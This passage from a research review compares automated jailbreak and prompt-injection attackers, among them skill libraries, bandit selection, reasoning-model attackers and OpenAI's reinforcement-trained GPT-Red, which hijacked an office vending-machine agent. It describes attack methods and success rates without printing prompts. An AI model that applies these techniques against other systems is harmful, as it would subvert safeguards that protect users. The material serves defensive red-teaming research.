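Compared with random order, UCB ordering added 8.1 points on AdvBench and 7.4 on HarmBench. It also cut the average number of calls from 5.98 to 4.14 on AdvBench and from 6.24 to 4.63 on HarmBench. On HarmBench, the skill library beat TAP even in random order, so its 13.5-point lead with UCB ordering comes from both the library and the ordering. On AdvBench, the library in random order was 7 points behind TAP, and UCB ordering only just made up the difference.

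The gain from ordering depends on the budget being smaller than the library. With sixteen calls, the program would reach every skill in any order. If each skill produces the same result whenever it runs, the success rate would then be the same, and good ordering would only save queries.

The AdvBench average also masks differences between target models. JailbreakSkill led on the four open-weight models and GPT-4.1, but it lost to TAP on GPT-5.4 (13.9% against 19.6%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (64.4% against 73.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41.9% against 66.5%). PAIR did better than both on GPT-5.4, with 29.4%. The developers of these three models may have trained them against published methods, which would give a prompt written for the particular goal an advantage over a known transformation. But JailbreakSkill led on all eight targets on HarmBench, which does not support this explanation.

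### Turning failures into new strategies

JailbreakSkill's second stage tries to fill the gaps in the library. The program groups the unsolved goals by category of harm, and a language model looks for patterns in the failed attempts. The model then writes a new skill by refining an existing one, combining parts of several, or discovering a procedure for a kind of failure that the library does not cover. The program tests the new skill on the unsolved goals and keeps it if it solves at least one. This threshold is low, since one mistake by the judge could be enough to admit a useless skill.

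Wen and colleagues report that this evolution raised the average success rate by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench. Both gains include extra queries. The "before" figures allow ten calls per goal and the "after" figures allow thirty, and they cover only five of the eight targets. The paper also has results for the other attackers at ten and thirty calls, so one can average those over the same five targets:

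| Attacker | AdvBench, 10 to 30 calls | Gain | HarmBench, 10 to 30 calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 56.7% to 74.2% | 17.5 | 54.5% to 67.9% | 13.4 |
| TAP | 62.8% to 75.1% | 12.3 | 39.8% to 51.1% | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 33.2% to 46.5% | 13.3 | 33.2% to 43.5% | 10.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 41.1% to 57.5% | 16.4 | 45.7% to 63.5% | 17.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.5% to 52.5% | 26.0 | 17.9% to 39.7% | 21.8 |

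Twenty more calls gave other attackers gains that roughly match most of JailbreakSkill's reported gain. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario without evolving new skills, gained about as much as JailbreakSkill on AdvBench and more on HarmBench. AutoDAN-Turbo gained the most, which fits the idea that accumulated strategies help more over time, but it also started lowest and had the most room to improve. At thirty calls, TAP was slightly ahead of JailbreakSkill on AdvBench.

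The exception is GPT-5.4, against which JailbreakSkill's success rate on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while no other attacker gained more than about 16 points. On the other four targets, JailbreakSkill gained just under 10 points on average, compared with 13 for TAP.

A transfer test makes it unlikely that extra queries explain the GPT-5.4 result. Wen and colleagues tested seven evolved skills on goals held back from the evolution stage, with one call per goal. One skill evolved against GPT-5.4 succeeded on 46.5% of these goals against that model, more than three times the original library's rate with ten calls, although the library was tested on different goals that may have been harder. The same skill scored 77.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 58.4% on GLM 5.2, neither of which was used in the evolution stage. Another skill that reached 44.4% on GPT-5.4 never worked on GLM 5.2, so some evolved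 skills are much more specific to their target than others.

In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let a coding agent rewrite the program that produces the attacks. In each cycle, the agent reads detailed results from the last one, forms a hypothesis about why the score moved, and edits the program. A fixed test then runs the new version for five minutes. An edit stays only if a combined score improves. Attack success makes up 60% of this score, and diversity, novelty and coverage of harm categories and targets make up the rest.

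Gautam and colleagues tested how much this freedom matters by running the agent for 30 cycles under each of three sets of rules, starting from the same nine techniques and with GPT-4.1 as the target. The first set let the agent tune only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second also let it add techniques to the library as written templates and edit the general instructions. The third let it change any part of the program.

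| What the agent could change | Average success, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 46% | 55% |
| Library and parameters | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

These figures are shares of attempts, not goals. Rewriting code beat adding to the library by 14.9 percentage points and beat tuning parameters by 33.4, before rounding. The first set of rules, parameter tuning, comes close to pure selection, since the agent could do little except shift weight towards techniques that worked, and it soon ran out of improvements. The agent could add new methods under the other two sets of rules, and it did much better under both.

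The gap between the library and the whole program is harder to interpret. It is only 2 points in the best cycles, and a red-teamer who wanted one strong attacker would keep the version from the best cycle. The later averages presumably include edits that the program then discarded, and they are also affected by the demand for novelty. A new template looked novel for only one or two cycles, so the library agent had to keep moving away from methods that already worked. An agent that can write code to combine techniques in many ways can more easily produce prompts that look new.

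Two further details complicate the ranking. The library agent's largest single improvement came from rewriting its general instructions to include advice about the target, not from adding a technique. The unrestricted agent changed how often the program attempted each category of harm, which could raise the success rate by shifting attempts towards easier categories. Gautam and colleagues compared the agents on only one target and say that stronger targets might widen or narrow the gap.

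Their longer runs suggest that new strategies matter most when the old ones have stopped working. Against four moderately defended models, three of the original techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the original techniques levelled off at a success rate of 1–2%, and 97% of the successes came from two methods the agent added later, one based on encoding and the other on long contexts. JailbreakSkill's jump on GPT-5.4 is consistent with this pattern. These results don't show whether the strategies are new in kind, since recombining known methods can also raise the success rate.

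### Choosing without reasoning

JailbreakSkill's UCB ranking is arithmetic on past scores, and a program can compute it without reading the request, the reply or the description of the skill. The gains from selection therefore don't show that attackers benefit from thinking about strategy.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested how well bandit algorithms could learn to choose among 70 known jailbreaks when attacking 15 open-weight models. For each model, an algorithm first tried one jailbreak on each of about 9,000 harmful requests, recording only whether it succeeded. It then used what it had learned to choose one jailbreak for each of 1,239 new requests.

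One of the algorithms, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each jailbreak. At each step it draws a random value from every range and uses the jailbreak with the highest draw, so it settles on the best jailbreaks as the ranges narrow. It beat uniform random choice by about 37 points. Another algorithm, EXP3, adjusts the probability of choosing each jailbreak after every result, and gained about 27 points.

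The advantage came from matching the jailbreak to the target. The best jailbreak overall had an average success rate of about 73% across the 15 models, but only 6% on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Thompson sampling found a better option for that model and reached 49%. The absolute rates overstate how well every method works, because the targets answered about 44% of the test requests without any jailbreak. This does not explain the differences between selection methods, since all of them were tested on the same requests.

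Shukla and colleagues also tried algorithms that take the content of each request into account. These often did worse than algorithms that ignore it, though they should do better if the right jailbreak depends on the request. In a test on subject areas that the algorithms had not explored, Thompson sampling averaged 84.6% and EXP3 73.0%, while the three context-aware methods averaged 69.7%, 54.1% and 47.2%. Shukla and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect the way they represented requests as numbers. The result still raises doubts about attackers that retrieve strategies by similarity, because it suggests that knowing the target can matter more than matching the strategy to the request.

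Bandits have to spend attempts on exploration, which a reasoning attacker might avoid. When Shukla and colleagues removed the exploration phase, the success rates of their bandit algorithms fell sharply. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes the same limit for a bandit that chooses among models trained in different attack styles. It outperforms a rival attacker only when the budget allows enough exploration to find the best style. A language model can read the descriptions of the available attacks and make a sensible first choice without any data. AutoRedTeamer's 0.43 without memory, compared with 0.12 for random selection, may reflect this kind of prior knowledge.

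So reasoning could well help with the first few choices against an unfamiliar target, and matter less as results accumulate. Zhou and colleagues' ablation cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of past results, because random selection uses neither. They would also need to test a bandit with the same library, record and number of calls. If it matched 0.69, the language model would add nothing to the selection beyond what the counts provide. A bandit could not replace the language model in writing new strategies, because it can only choose among existing ones.

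## The case that a capable reasoning model needs little scaffolding

A reasoning model already does some of what the earlier designs add through separate components. Before each message, it can plan, consider why the target refused and compare possible next moves, all in text that the target never receives. If it does this well enough, a separate planner, prompt optimiser or strategy library would add little, and a red-teamer could replace most of these components with one set of instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues make this argument most directly, and conclude that the additional scaffolding in earlier research "is no longer necessary". Panfilov and colleagues provide broader evidence on the related question of how attack success changes with the general capability of the attacker and the target.

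### One set of instructions for four attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacked nine targets, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 4 Sonnet. The 70 goals covered seven categories of harm, such as cybercrime, poison and drugs. Grok 3 generated the goals and the researchers checked them by hand. They did not use AdvBench because they found many of its requests redundant, nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable.

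The attacker received the goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. The target received only a generic system prompt. After an opening "Hi!" and the target's reply, the two models exchanged messages for ten turns without human supervision. The target's input included the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up context as Crescendo does. No program chose strategies, erased refusals or rewrote weak messages.

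Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. A goal counted as achieved only if a reply reached 5, which required guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. This standard is much stricter than the one many jailbreak papers use.

### What the 97% counts

The attackers achieved 68 of the 70 goals, a headline success rate of 97.14%. A goal counts as achieved if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets, which allows 36 conversations and 360 replies per goal. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of a top score, about 97% of goals would have at least one. Real top scores cluster on certain goals and targets, so this calculation doesn't describe the experiment, but it shows why the 97% doesn't measure how often a typical attacker succeeds against a typical target.

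One weak target, DeepSeek-V3, could account for most of the total. It gave top-scoring replies on 63 goals, so the other eight targets added only five more. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B each gave such replies on 50 goals, GPT-4o on 43, o4-mini on 24 and Llama 3.1 70B on 23. Claude 4 Sonnet did so on only two (2.86%), even with all four attackers' attempts combined.

The attackers' success rates also differed widely. The rates below combine all nine targets, so each attacker had up to 90 replies in which to achieve a goal.

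| Attacker | Goals achieved, of 70 | Average harm score | Refusals, of 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (90%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 (87%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 (13%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

With only 70 goals, the order of the top two is uncertain. In their preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 81–95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77–93% for Grok 3 Mini. Qwen3's interval, 7–23%, is far below both.

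The judging also adds uncertainty. On 100 replies, the judges' average scores agreed closely with those of the three researchers, with an intraclass correlation of 0.925 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the judges agreed only moderately with each other on the exact score, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516, which corrects for chance agreement. Success requires a score of exactly 5, so the weaker agreement matters more than the high correlation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 also judged their own replies when they served as targets.

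### The attacker that did not reason

In one of two control experiments, the researchers sent each goal directly to the targets as a plain request. The average harm score was below 0.5, and even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to only three of the 70 requests, so the targets did not simply answer every request. But a single request differs from a ten-turn conversation in many ways, so this control cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

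The other control comes closer. Hagendorff and colleagues reported it in the version that *Nature Communications* published in February 2026, but not among the results in the August 2025 preprint. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, the same instructions and used it as the attacker. They chose it because its relatively weak safety training made it less likely to refuse. The average harm score was 0.885, and four of the 900 replies reached the maximum. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is "essential" for high success rates.

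DeepSeek-V3's rate of four in 900, or 0.44%, is a share of replies, so it can't be compared directly with the 97% and 90% figures, which are shares of goals. Across the reasoning attackers, the share of replies with a top score ranged from 2.31% for goals about drugs to 7.89% for goals about cybercrime. By this measure, the reasoning attackers did about 5 to 18 times better than DeepSeek-V3, which is a large difference but much smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

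The two DeepSeek models can also be compared by the share of goals each achieved. The control used a random subset of goals and produced 900 replies, which is what ten goals would produce with nine targets and ten turns. Its four top-scoring replies can cover at most four of those ten goals, while DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the full set. An attacker with a true success rate of 90% would achieve four or fewer of ten random goals only about once in 7,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two models.

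R1 and V3 are also better matched than most pairs. DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, so they share their size and most of their knowledge. They differ in their later training, and the largest part of that difference was R1's training to reason. Still, this is one pair of models, and later training can also change a model's persistence, style and willingness to attack.

Qwen3, a reasoning model, is the main problem for the conclusion, because trained reasoning was evidently not enough to make it a good attacker. It had the same instructions, but its average harm score of 0.55 was lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.885. It also didn't clearly achieve more of its goals, reaching 13% of them while DeepSeek-V3 reached between one and four out of ten.

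Earlier results suggest that a reasoning model is not strictly necessary. X-Teaming achieved most of its goals against GPT-4o without one. Its goals, judge and budget were different, so its results can't be compared directly with DeepSeek-R1's. But they do mean that a reasoning model is "essential", at most, for an attacker with few other aids. DeepSeek-V3 was such an attacker. It had no hidden scratchpad, optimiser or planner, and its instructions had been refined for the reasoning attackers through extensive pretesting.

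Hagendorff and colleagues tested a defence by adding a fixed note to every message that reached the target, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for harmful content or escalated towards it. With the note in place and DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten random goals, five of 900 replies reached the maximum harm score, and the average score fell from 1.844 to 0.855. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had almost the same figures against undefended targets, so the note reduced R1's results by about as much as replacing R1 with V3. The researchers did not measure how often the note made targets refuse harmless requests, and they gave the attacker no instructions for getting around it.

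### How much scaffolding was left

The experiment had no elaborate program around the attacker, but its system prompt explained that the attack would run over several turns, described how to handle refusals and suggested persuasive strategies. When Hagendorff and colleagues replaced this prompt with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. The original instructions are themselves a light scaffold, so the experiment found that light scaffolding matters compared with none.

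This weakens one contrast the researchers draw with earlier work. They object that GOAT's instructions limit what the attacker can try by defining its strategies in advance. But their own instructions also suggested strategies, which their attackers mostly used. The reasoning GOAT writes before each message is the part that a reasoning model could plausibly do without.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not test whether scaffolding has become unnecessary. They describe their contribution as "conceptual rather than comparative" and did not run GOAT, X-Teaming or any other framework on the same goals and targets. They would also have needed to give DeepSeek-R1 a richer scaffold and see whether it improved. There was little room for improvement against DeepSeek-V3, but plenty against Claude 4 Sonnet, where four reasoning attackers achieved only two goals between them.

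The practical claim holds up better. A person with no special expertise can paste instructions into a reasoning model and leave it to attack. This worked on a large share of goals for many of the 2025 targets, without a trained attacker or a library that took thousands of calls to build. Writing the instructions took expertise, but anyone who has them can reuse them, which is why the researchers withheld theirs.

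### Where the attackers went wrong

Qwen3 failed mainly because it revealed its plans and confused its role, not because the targets were hard to persuade. It often listed the questions it intended to ask, or explained its strategy, in its messages to the target, which could then recognise the attack. It did this even though the system prompt told it not to and it had a hidden scratchpad for planning. In some conversations it also behaved as though its job were to prevent a jailbreak, and steered the discussion back to safe subjects. Its targets refused in 32% of their replies, compared with 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's targets.

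Simple scaffolding might have fixed some of this. A fixed format like GOAT's, or a check that blocks any message describing the attack, could have kept Qwen3's plans private. A short reminder of its role before each turn might have reduced the confusion. Nobody knows how well Qwen3 would have done with these aids, but its 13% was measured with one particular set of instructions and is a poor guide to how well the model can persuade.

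DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a different weakness: they stopped early. Once the target had produced harmful content, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised the jailbreak, cited ethical constraints and stopped. At other times it summarised the target's answers instead of asking for more. Gemini usually thanked the target and asked for nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for deeper explanations and practical applications.

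Stopping after a top-scoring reply doesn't reduce the number of goals an attacker achieves, but it lowers the average harm score because the remaining turns are harmless. This explains how DeepSeek-R1 could achieve slightly more goals than Grok 3 Mini and still have a lower average. Stopping early may have hurt Gemini more, since Hagendorff and colleagues say that it typically withdrew before the score reached the maximum. Gemini provoked the fewest refusals of the four but achieved 13 fewer goals than DeepSeek-R1. An attacker that avoids refusals by asking for less will fail under a strict judge, even if it looks skilful on each turn.

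This makes it harder to treat attack success as a measure of reasoning. An attacker also has to accept the task, remember its role, hide its plan from the target and continue until the target has given everything the goal requires. Safety training can lead even a model that reasons very well to refuse the task or stop too early.

### Capability on both sides

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude more broadly that as models become better at reasoning, they also become better at undermining the safety training of other models, including earlier and less capable ones. They call this "alignment regression". Four attackers are too few to establish such a trend. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs from many model families and sizes, using four LLM-based attack methods with up to 25 attempts per goal.

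Attack success rose with the attacker's general capability and fell sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's, so the important quantity was the gap between the two. A model that easily breaks last year's systems may do badly against this year's.

The fitted curve puts numbers on this. The measure of capability is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. Call the attacker's score *a* and the target's *t*, both as fractions. The curve converts each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and subtracts:

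gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)).

It then relates the gap to the log-odds of attack success:

ln(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

Suppose that the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.80. The attacker's log-odds are ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 and the target's are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The right-hand side of the second equation is then about −2.34, which converts back to a success rate of 9%. Reversing the roles changes the sign of the gap:

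| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 68% |

The middle row depends only on the intercept, so the predicted success rate is 31% for any two models with equal scores. To succeed on half the goals, an attacker needs a clearly higher score than its target, for example 0.72 against 0.62. This is a problem for a developer testing its best model, because a stronger attacker may not exist, and the natural substitute, another copy of the same model, is predicted to succeed on 31% of goals.

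On the log-odds scale, a given difference in scores counts for more near the top. An attacker at 0.60 and a target at 0.50 have a gap of 0.41, for which the curve predicts 48%. At 0.95 and 0.85, the gap is 1.21 and the prediction is 79%. Small errors in the benchmark also matter more near the top. With two models at 0.92 and 0.90, the curve predicts 41% when the higher scorer attacks and 23% when the lower one does, and a few ambiguous questions could reverse their order. Most current models score near the top of older benchmarks, so predictions based on those scores are likely to be noisy.

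In AutoDAN-Turbo's library experiment, a stronger attacker helped far more than extra strategies did, which is consistent with the attacker trend found by Panfilov and colleagues. But both results come from attackers working inside a scaffold. Every attacker in the Panfilov study used one of the four attack methods, so the trend shows that better models get more out of a method, but not that they would do equally well without one.

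### Resistance and capability

The other half of the curve, in which more capable targets resist better, is less certain. Panfilov and colleagues report outliers, which are to be expected because two developers can train equally capable models but put very different amounts of work into safety. In the results from Hagendorff and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, resisted on more than twice as many goals as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model with better benchmark scores.

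Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports an even weaker link in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The R² between capability benchmarks and resistance to jailbreaks is 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The institute jailbroke every system it tested, taking about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. General capability can hardly explain a thirtyfold difference between subjects, and Davies attributes the improvements to engineering investment in safeguards.

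The two findings may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues included models with a wide range of capability, while the institute's results concern frontier systems, which are much closer in capability. A narrow range weakens any correlation, so differences in safeguards have the larger effect. A very weak model may also be easy to jailbreak partly because it fails to detect where a conversation is leading, and that problem would shrink as models improve. For a developer choosing an attacker to test a frontier model, the curve is probably less useful for what it predicts about the target than for what it predicts about the attacker, because the target's safeguards will matter more than its MMLU-Pro score.

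### Persuasion and judging

Panfilov and colleagues also found that attack success correlated with high scores on the benchmark's social-science subjects. This makes sense if jailbreaking is largely a matter of persuasion. In the other study, Hagendorff and colleagues found that attackers often used persuasion, with flattery or rapport-building in 85% of their messages, an educational or research framing in 69% and a hypothetical framing in 66%.

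The correlation is some evidence against attributing attack success entirely to trained reasoning. Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. If that training explained attack success, we would expect success to correlate at least as strongly with scores in mathematics and physics as with scores in the social sciences. This evidence is weak because models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, and modest differences between correlations can easily arise by chance.

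The judge experiment by Panfilov and colleagues bears more directly on scaffolding. In a loop like PAIR's, a better judge could help by guiding the attacker to write better prompts or by picking the best of the prompts it would have written anyway. They found that the choice of judge affected the selection of prompts more than their quality.

The choice of judge inside the loop therefore matters a lot when a red-teamer can submit only one of 25 candidate attacks, and much less when all 25 count and a separate judge scores them afterwards. The result also suggests that the quality of the attacks depends more on the attacker model than on the scores it receives. This fits the view that capability can replace some scaffolding, but only for one component. A score carries little information, and the finding does not rule out gains from a written diagnosis or a longer plan.

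### Separating reasoning from capability

Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning. A model with a higher MMLU-Pro score is usually also larger or newer, follows long instructions more reliably, knows more about the subject of the goal and writes more convincingly. Any of these could make it a better attacker. Training a model to reason also raises its benchmark scores, so those scores partly reflect reasoning. We therefore can't tell from the curve how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

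One could make some progress by checking, in data like Panfilov and colleagues', whether reasoning models succeed more often than the curve predicts from their benchmark scores. If they do, reasoning helps attackers in some way that the benchmark doesn't measure. If they fall on the curve, a red-teamer could choose an attacker by capability and ignore how its developer achieved it. The comparison would be imperfect, because a non-reasoning model with the same score would probably be larger.

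A better experiment would use a single model and switch its reasoning on and off. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) does this with target models, comparing thinking mode, in which they reason before answering, with non-thinking mode. It reports that attacks succeeded more often in thinking mode in almost every case. The capability curve would predict the opposite, because thinking usually makes a model better at hard problems and a stronger target should be harder to attack.

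The same switch could be used on the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B can both run with thinking turned off, so Hagendorff and colleagues could have compared each model with thinking on and off, using the same instructions, goals and targets. Repeating the comparison with a brief instruction, their own system prompt and a full scaffold like GOAT's would also test the claim about scaffolding. If the claim is right, the full scaffold should help a great deal with thinking off and hardly at all with thinking on. Including Claude 4 Sonnet among the targets would help, because an easy target would give high scores in every condition and hide the difference.

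Telling a non-reasoning attacker to think first may not be enough for it to catch up with a reasoning model. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports that an attacker's attacks worked no better when a prompt alone required it to write out its thinking. Thinking improved the results significantly after the attacker was fine-tuned on examples that paired a thought process with an attack. If the same holds for larger models, a private scratchpad alone would not have brought DeepSeek-V3 up to R1's level, because V3 would also have needed training in how to use it.

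## The case for training the attacker instead of scaffolding it

The *Jailbreak-R1* result suggests that an attacker benefits from thinking only after being trained to use it. If so, a developer could put less effort into writing instructions for the attacker and more into training it. On this view, a model learns red-teaming by attacking targets that resist and finding out which attacks worked. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and adjusts the model to make similar ones more likely. In self-play, the target trains at the same time, so attacks that worked earlier may stop working.

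The idea of training the attacker is a few years old. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues trained an attacker for both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections and rewarded it for varied attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and target. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to automate red-teaming of the company's browser agent. OpenAI trained GPT-Red (July 2026) on a much larger scale, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

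### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, a reasoning model and OpenAI's best at the time. It has a terminal, in which it can write files and run code, and a tool that sends a draft attack to the target. The tool returns what the target did, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and try again. Each round of training has seven steps:

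1. The program picks a task, a target and a point in the task where untrusted text comes in, such as a search result, an email or a local file.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target leak simulated private data, and some information about the task. This is usually the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the target and submits one final attack. The program discards the test runs.
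4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the target carries on with the task from there.
6. The program scores both models.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the indirect prompt injection tasks, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack keeps to the rules and achieves the goal. The target earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task, so it can't earn a reward by refusing to do anything. In the jailbreak tasks, a judge uses a rubric to score how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise that score, and the target is trained to lower it.

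The validity checks limit GPT-Red to what a real outsider could do. GPT-Red may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break these limits, and in some tasks they also enforce a format or a maximum length. For jailbreaks, they reject requests to put harmful content they already contain into another form, and conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

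These checks don't catch everything. In the tasks about conflicting instructions, OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. For example, an attacker could make a harmless request, and the scoring program would count the target's ordinary answer as a violation. These successes result from a flaw in the test and are weak evidence about the target's security.

### Why the targets have to change

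OpenAI also tried simpler training. When only the attacker learned, it did well mainly against the target it had trained on and was more likely to settle on one style of attack. OpenAI reports this without data. When a single target learned alongside the attacker, the attacker often still settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many targets helped, especially when they were robust to different attacks, because no single trick then worked on all of them. OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed targets, then replayed the attacks found for one target on the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's own weaknesses.

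In a set of smaller runs, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, old or new, so the attacker was improving generally and not just adapting to the latest target.

These runs also compared how useful trained and scaffolded attackers were to the target's developer. Some targets trained against a frozen attacker, whose weights stay fixed, and others against a frozen attacker with the query tool. A third group trained against an attacker that was also learning, and these targets improved fastest and ended up the most robust. For a developer that wants attacks as training data, this result is probably more relevant than any success rate.

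### Separating the harness from the training

The query tool and terminal are a scaffold, or harness, so comparing GPT-Red with a plain model would mix the effects of the harness and the training. OpenAI first tested the harness on its own. The attacker was a frozen internal model trained to be helpful without regard to safety, and the target was a GPT-5-series model. In each task, the attacker had to write a low-priority message that made the target break a higher-priority instruction.

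One version of the attacker made independent attempts, as in best-of-N sampling. The other used the tool to query the target in sequence and saw the result each time. Both did better with more queries, but the sequential attacker had the higher ASR at the same number of queries, most clearly when that number was large. This comparison, which the Crescendo, GOAT and X-Teaming papers lack, shows that reacting to results can raise ASR beyond what extra attempts alone achieve. It doesn't show which part of the results matters, because the tool returns judges' feedback and probabilities as well as the target's behaviour.

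The more important experiment adds training and uses scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people wrote indirect prompt injections. OpenAI removed the human attacks, had its own models write new ones, and tested the new attacks on GPT-5.1.

| Attacker | Query harness | Trained to attack | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | – | – | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one attack | No | No | About level with the human red-teamers |
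| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | Significantly higher |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | 84%, the highest of the four |

OpenAI's written accounts give percentages only for the first and last rows, but the order of the rows is informative by itself. Without the harness, one of the best models of early 2026 wrote attacks no better than people's. The harness improved the attacks without any training, and training improved them further. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so the last two rows compare the same model before and after it learned to attack, which controls for more than almost any other comparison of attackers does.

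The result supports combining training with scaffolding more than replacing scaffolding with training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to use the harness and partly credits that training for its strength. GPT-Red tended to call the tool more often than GPT-5.5 did, which would raise its success rate even if its individual attacks were no better. But it also succeeded more often when both models made the same number of calls.

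However, tool calls may not be a reliable count of queries. In one run on a different kind of task, GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five variants of an attack five times each. OpenAI points out that scripts like this let the attacker query the target more without a separate tool call for every small change. If GPT-Red could do the same in the competition scenarios, and did it more than GPT-5.5, it would have made more queries than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tool calls.

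The comparison with people is less exact. OpenAI's announcement describes the 13% and 84% as shares of scenarios, while the paper reports the same comparison as average ASR. If the human figure is an average over individual attacks, it could include many weak entries, whereas GPT-Red submits only its final choice after testing. OpenAI also cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

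### New tasks and new targets

OpenAI also gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. This test used a different harness that let the attacker move between tasks, carry lessons from one to the next and choose what to attack. Each attacker had three independent runs. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones and used fewer tokens relative to what it achieved. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because a good general model can already find the obvious weaknesses and training should help most once those are exhausted.

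A third test, outside the laboratory's usual environments, targeted an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it at the same price, and cancelling another customer's order. The test covered only one system, and OpenAI says the simulation closely mirrored it. Most outside attackers would have to build such a simulation themselves.

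The evidence on new targets is thinner than the evidence on new tasks. OpenAI collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on GPT versions that weren't used in that training, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often, but those models were also less robust. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar pattern in a red-teaming competition, where attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A harder test than these older models would therefore be a more robust model that had never trained against GPT-Red's attacks, preferably from another developer, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

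Some of GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5 could come from losing a reluctance to attack rather than from gaining skill. GPT-5.5's safety training may make it hesitate to attack another model or stop early, as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini did. GPT-5.5 can't have refused every time, since it roughly matched the human red-teamers, but their success rate was low enough that it could have refused often and still matched it.

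### Skill and willingness in smaller attackers

Microsoft researchers tested this more directly with much smaller models. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained jailbreak attackers with a method called AdvGRPO. It builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same goal. If an attack earns reward *r*, and the rewards in its group have average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is roughly

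(*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

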